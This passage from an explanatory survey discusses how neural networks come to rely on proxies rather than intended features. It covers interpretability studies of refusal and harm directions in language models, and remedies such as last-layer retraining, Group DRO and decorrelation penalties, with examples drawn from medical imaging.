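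The same study used activation patching to find out what refusal depends on in the model OLMo 3. Reblitz-Richardson took 42 pairs of matched requests and copied from one request to the other the part of the activations that lay in a three-dimensional space separating moral from neutral texts. Copying more of this space increased the effect on the model's moral judgements, but the effect on refusal levelled off at what a single harm direction achieved. About three-quarters of the influence on refusal came from outside the space.

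OLMo 3 therefore seems to use a representation of harm when it refuses, along with much else that the experiment did not identify, some of which could be phrasing. The result may not hold for other models, since refusal in Llama depended on a broader range of moral content and the sample was too small to settle the question for Qwen.

### Commands and statements

A 2026 experiment posted on an online forum tested phrasing directly and reached a more sceptical conclusion. It used 20 sets of four sentences, with harmful and neutral content each phrased as a command and as a statement. One set had commands asking for tutorials on making a bomb and a candle, and statements about bombs and candles. The experiment measured the position of all 80 sentences along a supposed refusal direction in nine models, from the 82-million-parameter DistilGPT-2 to Llama 3.1 8B.

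Phrasing had an average partial eta squared of 0.638, and content had one of 0.083. This statistic compares the variation that goes with one factor to the variation that no factor explains:

η_p² = SS_factor / (SS_factor + SS_error).

SS is a sum of squares, the usual measure of variation. Suppose phrasing accounts for 176 units of variation, content accounts for 9, and 100 remain among sentences of the same type. The value for phrasing is then 176/(176 + 100) = 0.638, and the value for content is 9/(9 + 100) = 0.083. The author described the effect of phrasing as eight times larger, but in this example phrasing accounts for nearly 20 times as much variation as content. The two values need not add up to 1, because the calculation for each factor leaves out the other.

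The phrasing effect appeared in all nine models, while the content effect was statistically significant in five. These results do not justify the paper's suggestions that the refusal direction mostly reflects grammar and that harmfulness may not be linearly encoded.

The author computed the direction from 15 pairs of typical reply openings, such as "I can't" and "Of course", rather than from harmful and harmless requests. Those two phrases differ in tone and grammar, and neither has harmful content. Some of the nine models had no chat training, so the direction may have had nothing to do with refusal in them. The result is therefore weak evidence about the directions that Arditi, Zhao and their colleagues computed.

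Averaging activations over the whole sentence also reduced the effect of content. Language models of this kind process text from left to right, so a word can't affect the activations before it. In "Write a tutorial on how to make a bomb", replacing the last word leaves the activations for the first eight words unchanged. If each word is one token, averaging shrinks the difference to a ninth. Turning the command into a statement changes nearly every token, so averaging shrinks that difference less.

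More fundamentally, a weak effect on one axis doesn't rule out a strong effect on another. Imagine activations with two numbers, one for phrasing (5 for a command, −5 for a statement) and one for harm (1 for harmful, −1 for neutral). A direction that adds them gives these scores:

| | Harmful | Neutral |
|---|---|---|
| Command | 6 | 4 |
| Statement | −4 | −6 |

Phrasing accounts for 25/26 (about 96%) of the variation in these scores. But the harm number alone perfectly separates harmful from neutral sentences, so a linear probe could easily classify them.

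The author tried a second direction, computed from pairs of commands that differed only in content. Phrasing still dominated, at 0.613 compared with 0.006 for content. But using only commands doesn't make a direction insensitive to phrasing. The author also took the first principal component of the differences within the pairs, the line along which those differences vary most. The standard version of this method first subtracts the average difference, which would contain any component shared by all the harmful requests. If the author used the standard version, it would have removed much of the signal the experiment was meant to detect.

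Changing a command into a general statement that people can make bombs from household chemicals may reduce the danger as well as change the grammar, because the statement doesn't ask for anything. A question and a command that ask for the same information would make a fairer comparison.

Phrasing remains a concern for harm directions. Llorente-Saguer found that every AdvBench prompt ended in a full stop, compared with 0.1% of Alpaca prompts, so final punctuation alone separated the two datasets with an AUROC above 0.99. He removed the punctuation before fitting any directions. *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* (2026) computed a refusal direction from the same two datasets, using 450 prompts from each. Phrasing can also affect refusal. According to *Refuse without Refusal*, training on standard refusal statements makes models' refusals depend more on superficial cues.

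### Has anyone controlled for both?

No published study appears to have tested a harm direction while varying harm, refusal and phrasing independently. Zhao and colleagues separated harm from refusal but not from phrasing. The forum experiment varied phrasing and content but did not measure a harm direction like theirs.

Some experiments come closer to separating harm from refusal and phrasing. Llorente-Saguer's directions, fitted to AdvBench and Alpaca, separated HarmBench from XSTest's harmless questions with an average AUROC of 0.979, including in models that don't refuse. Alarming words alone are unlikely to explain this, because XSTest's harmless questions contain them too, but the two datasets also differ in style. *Decided Upstream, Written Late* found that harm detection was shared across languages, in middle layers where a probe could identify the language only 40% of the time (chance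 was 17%). A signal shared across languages can't depend on particular English words, but it could still depend on whether a prompt is phrased as a command, since translation preserves that.

A full test would need eight groups of requests, covering every combination of harmful or harmless, refused or accepted, and command or question. Some groups would be hard to fill, such as harmless questions that a model refuses. Models without chat training rarely refuse anything, so using them would largely avoid this problem and leave only four groups. A researcher could compute a harm direction from matched harmful and harmless commands, check whether it separates matched questions, and then repeat the question test on a chat model with random directions as a control.

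## Can training make a predictor rely on the hazard?

If a network encodes the hazard but bases its predictions on a proxy, replacing the readout might correct them. Researchers have tested this mainly on standard benchmarks for spurious correlations, which cover toxic comments and chest X-rays but also birds and hair colour. Other remedies change the training data or the whole network, and nearly all require knowing what the proxy is.

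### Retraining only the last layer

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, trained networks in the ordinary way on data with a strong proxy, then froze everything except the last layer. If e(x) stands for the activations that the frozen layers compute from an input x, the score is

score(x) = w · e(x) + b.

They discarded the old w and b and fitted new ones by logistic regression on a small dataset in which every combination of label and proxy was equally common. For Waterbirds, each fit used 532 pictures, compared with 4,795 in the original training set. Each fit included a penalty that pushed the weights on unnecessary features toward zero, and they averaged the weights from ten fits.

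| Task | Proxy | Worst group, before | Worst group, after | Average, before | Average, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbird or landbird | Background | 74.9% | 92.9% | 98.1% | 94.2% |
| Blond hair | Gender | 46.9% | 88.3% | 95.3% | 91.3% |
| Relation between two sentences | Negation words | 65.9% | 74.7% | 82.8% | 82.1% |
| Toxic comments | Mentions of identity groups | 55.6% | 70.1% | 92.1% | 87.2% |

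The new last layer could use only information that the frozen layers already contained, so the networks must have encoded the intended feature. Their original last layers had given too much weight to the proxy.

Another experiment shows that even the original readout used the birds to some extent. Kirichenko and colleagues trained a network on a version of Waterbirds in which the background always matched the bird. Its worst-group accuracy was 38.4% on ordinary test pictures but 94% when they replaced the backgrounds with plain grey, so the network could recognise the birds when the background wasn't misleading.

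### Where the useful features come from

Much of this information came from earlier training on other pictures. Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022), in *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, took a network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs, and fitted only a new last layer to Waterbirds. Its worst-group accuracy was 88.2%, compared with 92.9% when they first trained the whole network on Waterbirds. Everyday photographs include many birds but no collapsed lungs, so a medical classifier probably has to learn more of its features from the biased data.

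Networks can also learn the intended feature without such a head start. Kirichenko and colleagues used images like those in Shah and colleagues' digit-and-vehicle experiment, where networks had relied entirely on the digit. When the digit matched the label in 95% or 99% of the training images, a new readout could recover the vehicle almost as accurately as a network trained on vehicles alone. The few images where the digit didn't match made a large difference to what the network encoded about vehicles. When the digit always matched, the readout could no longer recover the vehicle this accurately, although it still worked when the harder half of the image showed clothing or another digit.

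A readout may work better on an earlier layer than on the last one. In *Intermediate Layer Classifiers for OOD generalization*, Uselis and Oh (2025) trained new readouts on earlier layers of frozen networks. On coloured digits, a readout from the best earlier layer was 16.8 percentage points more accurate than one from the last layer for a convolutional network, but only 1.1 points more accurate for a transformer. They chose the layer using examples from the changed conditions, so this method also needs some data in which the proxy fails.

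*On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (Hill, LaBonte and colleagues, 2025) varied the balance of the original and retraining data separately, and found clear gains from last-layer retraining only when the retraining data were better balanced than the original data. Some earlier studies had found that it helped even when both datasets were equally unbalanced, but the methods that had seemed to work without balanced data were in effect giving more weight to the rare groups.

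### Moles with coloured patches

A classifier can improve its worst-group accuracy without relying less on the proxy. In *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) applied last-layer retraining to photographs of skin lesions. In the training data, 46% of the benign lesions had a coloured patch on the skin nearby, and none of the malignant ones did. They digitally added patches to some malignant images so that retraining and testing could include this missing group.

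| Group | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| Benign, no patch | 94.3% | 77.7% |
| Benign, patch | 100% | 95.8% |
| Malignant, no patch | 64.4% | 85.8% |
| Malignant, patch | 65.0% | 98.6% |

Before retraining, the network detected malignant lesions about equally well with and without a patch, so patches don't explain why it missed so many of them. A likelier reason is that the training data contained 7.5 times as many benign images as malignant ones. The retraining data contained equal numbers of each, which makes a classifier more likely to label a lesion malignant. This would also explain why accuracy on benign lesions without a patch fell by nearly 17 points after retraining.

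After retraining, the classifier was more accurate on images with patches in both classes, so it was evidently not ignoring the patches. It may have learned to distinguish real patches, which appeared only on benign images, from digitally added ones, which appeared only on malignant images. Le and colleagues did not test this, but they found individual neurons that responded to the lesion when there was no patch and to the patch when there was one. Retraining the last layer can change how much weight such a neuron gets, but it can't separate the two responses.

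### Collapsed lungs and the missing group

Last-layer retraining only slightly improved the detection of collapsed lungs. Izmailov and colleagues tested how well the model distinguished healthy lungs from drained collapsed lungs, and healthy lungs from undrained ones. They reported the lower of the two AUROCs, which rose from 0.688 to 0.716.

Izmailov and colleagues couldn't construct a balanced set because the NIH data had no known examples of healthy patients with drains, so they fitted the new layer to all the available validation images. Without healthy patients who have drains, training doesn't penalize a classifier for treating a drain as proof of a collapsed lung. They say their aim here was good performance on patients without drains, which doesn't require the network to ignore drains altogether.

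### Making the missing examples

Developers can sometimes create a missing group, as Cooke and colleagues did when they retrained a network on edited X-rays. In *Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Text Classification via Automatically Generated Counterfactuals*, Wang and Culotta (2020) automatically generated matched counterexamples for text. In the book reviews they used, the word "free" predicted a negative label because reviewers often mentioned that a bad book had been free. Replacing "boring" with "interesting" turns the review "This was a free book that sounded boring to me" into a positive example. If every negative review with "free" gets a positive counterpart, the word no longer predicts the label.

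The method must first identify which words determine the label. It starts with words that an ordinary classifier weights heavily, then looks for pairs of reviews that have opposite labels and are nearly identical apart from one of those words, such as "This was an amazing book" and "This was a boring book." It then replaces the words it finds with their antonyms and reverses the label.

Classifiers trained on the original data were 10 to 37 percentage points less accurate on reviews that people had edited to reverse their meaning than on ordinary reviews. Training with the generated examples raised accuracy on the edited reviews by 12 to 25 points. When people supplied 50 of the important words, the method worked about as well as training on 1,707 hand-edited reviews.

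Replacing words with their antonyms works better for opinions than for danger. Whether a question about killing is harmful usually depends on what the person wants to kill, and a list of antonyms can't supply a harmless target, so someone has to write or check the matched requests.

### Training for the worst group

Group distributionally robust optimisation, or Group DRO, makes the worst group the target of training. Ordinary training minimises the average loss over all examples. Sagawa and colleagues instead minimise

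max over g of L_g(θ),

where L_g is the average loss in group g and θ stands for the network's weights. Waterbirds on land make up 1.2% of the Waterbirds training set. If the loss is 2.0 for them and 0.1 for all other pictures, the overall average is only 0.12. The Group DRO objective is 2.0, so training has to improve that group first.

Group DRO requires a group label for every training example. It also stops helping once a large network has memorised the training data, because the loss is then close to zero in every group. On the hair-colour task, ordinary training and Group DRO both reached a worst-group accuracy of 41.1%. A much stronger penalty on large weights kept the networks from fitting the training data perfectly, and Group DRO then reached 86.7%, compared with 37.8% for ordinary training. Stopping training early had a similar effect.

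In the comparison by Kirichenko and colleagues, Group DRO's worst-group accuracy was within about three points of last-layer retraining on all four tasks. The two methods may achieve much the same thing. Izmailov and colleagues found that retraining the last layer of a Group DRO network for Waterbirds changed its worst-group accuracy from 90.7% to 89.9%, while the same procedure raised an ordinary network's from 68.9% to 91.1%. Group DRO had mostly improved how the last layer weighted the features, not the features themselves.

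### Finding the groups from the mistakes

*Just Train Twice* (2021) describes a method that doesn't need group labels for the training data. It trains one network in the ordinary way, then trains a second with extra weight on the examples the first misclassified. If the first network relies on a proxy, the proxy will be misleading in many of those examples.

Some theory supports this. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) shows that when a simplified network learns a strong proxy faster than the hazard early in training, the proxy determines whether the loss on each example rises or falls.

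A related method, Automatic Feature Reweighting, applies the same idea to the last layer. As Hill and colleagues describe it, each retraining example gets a weight proportional to

(1/n_y) · exp(−γ p),

where n_y is the number of examples with the same label, p is the probability that the first network gave to the correct label, and γ controls the strength of the effect. With γ = 5, an example with p = 0.10 gets about 70 times the weight of one with the same label and p = 0.95.

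The first network's mistakes are an imperfect guide to the proxy. Wrongly labelled and unusually faint cases also have high losses, and giving them more weight could make a medical classifier worse. *Towards Group Robustness in the presence of Partial Group Labels* (2022) points out that if the first network has memorised the training data, it makes too few mistakes to be useful.

In Kirichenko and colleagues' comparison, Just Train Twice scored 0.8 to 7.2 points lower than last-layer retraining on the worst group. Its training examples had no labels for the proxy, but it used a validation set with group labels to choose its settings, so somebody still had to identify the proxy.

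### Pushing the proxy out of the representation

Other remedies penalise a network for encoding the proxy. In February 2026, Müller and Berens compared several of them on three tasks: classifying handwritten digits, where the proxy was stroke thickness; detecting pleural effusion on chest X-rays, where it was the patient's sex; and detecting drusen, small deposits under the retina, where it was an artificial filter on the image. In the main experiments, the proxy and the label matched in 95% of the training images.

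Each network compressed an image into four numbers, two for the task (z₁) and two for the proxy (z₂). Most of the methods trained it to minimise

L_task and proxy + λ · D(z₁, z₂),

where the first term is the error in predicting both labels, D measures how strongly the two pairs of numbers depend on each other, and λ sets the size of the penalty. The adversarial method instead trains a second classifier to predict the proxy and changes the representation to make that classifier fail. Rebalancing leaves the network alone and shows it the rare combinations of label and proxy more often.

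The table gives AUROCs on test data where the correlation was reversed. The last two columns show, for the X-ray task, how often a simple classifier could identify the patient's sex from z₁ (50% is chance) and how long training took.

| Method | Digits | Effusion | Drusen | Sex identified | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.88 | 0.46 | 0.74 | 85% | 6 |
| Rebalancing | 0.97 | 0.84 | 0.90 | 67% | 2 |
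| Adversarial | 0.96 | 0.64 | 0.93 | 69% | 19 |
| Distance correlation | 0.92 | 0.49 | 0.88 | 76% | 14 |
| Distance correlation with rebalancing | 0.98 | 0.85 | 0.98 | 54% | 3 |
| Mutual information | 0.98 | 0.85 | 0.97 | 52% | 52 |
| Maximum mean discrepancy | 0.91 | 0.49 | 0.82 | 82% | 5 |

The best methods overall were the mutual-information penalty and the combination of distance correlation with rebalancing, but the penalty was far slower, taking 501 minutes on the digits compared with 3 for the combination. On the X-rays, rebalancing alone was about as accurate as either of them, although the patient's sex could still be predicted from its representation in 67% of cases. A network can therefore still encode a proxy that it no longer depends on heavily.

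Distance correlation probably needed rebalancing because its two goals conflict in the original data. When sex and effusion match in 95% of images, numbers that predict each of them well must also be related to each other. Rebalancing removes most of that relationship. This explanation is incomplete, though, because the mutual-information penalty worked well without rebalancing.

A more basic problem with maximum mean discrepancy is that it measures whether z₁ and z₂ have the same distribution, not whether they are independent. If the network copied z₁ into z₂, the penalty would be zero even though the two were completely dependent.

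The benefits also depended on how often the proxy matched the label in training. On the digits, the remedies helped little when the two matched in up to 85% of images, but the best ones raised the AUROC by about 0.25 to 0.30 when they matched in 98%. On the X-rays, several remedies helped even at 70% to 85%. These experiments used a single known proxy, which was labeled for every image. Similar methods did little for Fomin's prompt probes, where a prompt's source and its harmfulness overlapped much more.

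### Choosing causal features for a robot

In reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from rewards and penalties, a designer can leave the proxy out of the input. da Costa Cunha, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning*, tested this on CartPole, a simulation in which the agent balances a pole on a moving cart. They added spurious features to the agent's observations. Their algorithm, CausalPPO, which ignores such features by construction, reduced the performance gap they caused by 99.8% to 100%.

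This result is unsurprising, because an agent can't react to a feature it doesn't use. It is harder to know which features to exclude. CartPole has a few named measurements, such as the pole's angle, but a camera image has no list of causal and non-causal features. Even selecting the right features may not be enough. The learned reward that Tien and colleagues studied in the feeding task used the right features but combined them incorrectly.

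Sometimes the designer should keep a variable and adjust for it. Suppose a robot's operators choose a rough track mainly in dry weather. The track has a crash rate of 1% when dry and 20% when wet, and 90% of the recorded trips took place on dry days. A cost predictor trained on these records without the weather would learn a crash rate of 2.9%. If half of all days are wet and the robot always takes the track, the true rate is 10.5%. The survey gives the general formula

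P(R | s, do(a)) = Σ_z P(R | s, a, z) · P(z | s),

where R is the outcome, s the state, a the action and z the variable to adjust for, here the weather. The formula works only if z includes everything that influenced both the operators' choices and the outcome, and if the records contain enough trips in each kind of weather.

Neither approach helps if the hazard is missing from the input or the representation. The robots in the earlier experiments needed infrared data in training or a separate safety encoder.

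### The price of ignoring a useful proxy

Removing a proxy can make a predictor less accurate wherever the proxy still works. Suppose the figures in the earlier example, where the hazard feature was right 90% of the time and the proxy 95%, come from the hospital that supplied the training data. At another hospital, where the proxy is right only half the time, a rule that follows the proxy is only 50% accurate, while a rule based only on the hazard is still 90% accurate.

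The hazard rule is more accurate wherever the proxy is right less than 90% of the time. A developer who tests only at the first hospital will see the remedy lower accuracy by five points. In Kirichenko and colleagues' results, average accuracy, weighted by each group's share of the training data, fell by 0.7 to 4.9 points. Part of that drop may come from equalising the classes, as in the skin-lesion study.

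Rebalancing doesn't have to reduce accuracy on ordinary data. In Müller and Berens's X-ray task, it raised the AUROC on the original test set from 0.79 to 0.88. They had made the correlation between the shortcut and the label much stronger in the training data than it was in that test set, so relying on the shortcut helped little there.

### When the next hospital is different

A remedy that works on one hospital's data may not work elsewhere. In *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) studied models for radiology, dermatology and ophthalmology, using data that included six chest X-ray datasets from around the world. They treated demographic attributes as possible shortcuts and tested whether removing them made the models fairer across groups of patients.

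Removing the shortcuts narrowed the fairness gaps on data from the same source as the training set, while maintaining overall performance. But this fairness did not hold on data from other sources. The correction fitted the relationship between patients, images and diagnoses in one dataset, and that relationship can differ in others. For example, if older patients at a new hospital have milder disease, a model that does not use age may still miss more cases among them.

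Checking the remedy on held-out patients from the original hospital is therefore not enough. The study's 2023 preprint, *The Limits of Fair Medical Imaging AI In The Wild*, notes that the creators of medical AI products assessed their own products' efficacy, with no requirement for external validation. It suggests that monitoring a model in use may be more valuable than guarantees made beforehand.

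### Several proxies at once

Removing one shortcut can also leave others in place. In the COVID-19 data that DeGrave, Janizek and Lee studied, nearly all the positive X-rays came from one source, and the negative ones came from other hospitals and earlier years. Side markers, written annotations and image borders could all reveal the source. If a developer covers the markers, a model can still use the borders to predict the label.

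Because of gradient starvation, the network may learn to use the borders only once the markers are gone. Its score could then stay high on data from the same sources, and the developer might take this as evidence that the network has learned to recognize the disease.

Balancing the data by marker wouldn't prevent this either, unless it also broke the link between the diagnosis and the source. Müller and Berens cite evidence from the COVID-19 study that carefully selecting images to avoid such links can improve performance at other hospitals, even when it leaves fewer images for training.
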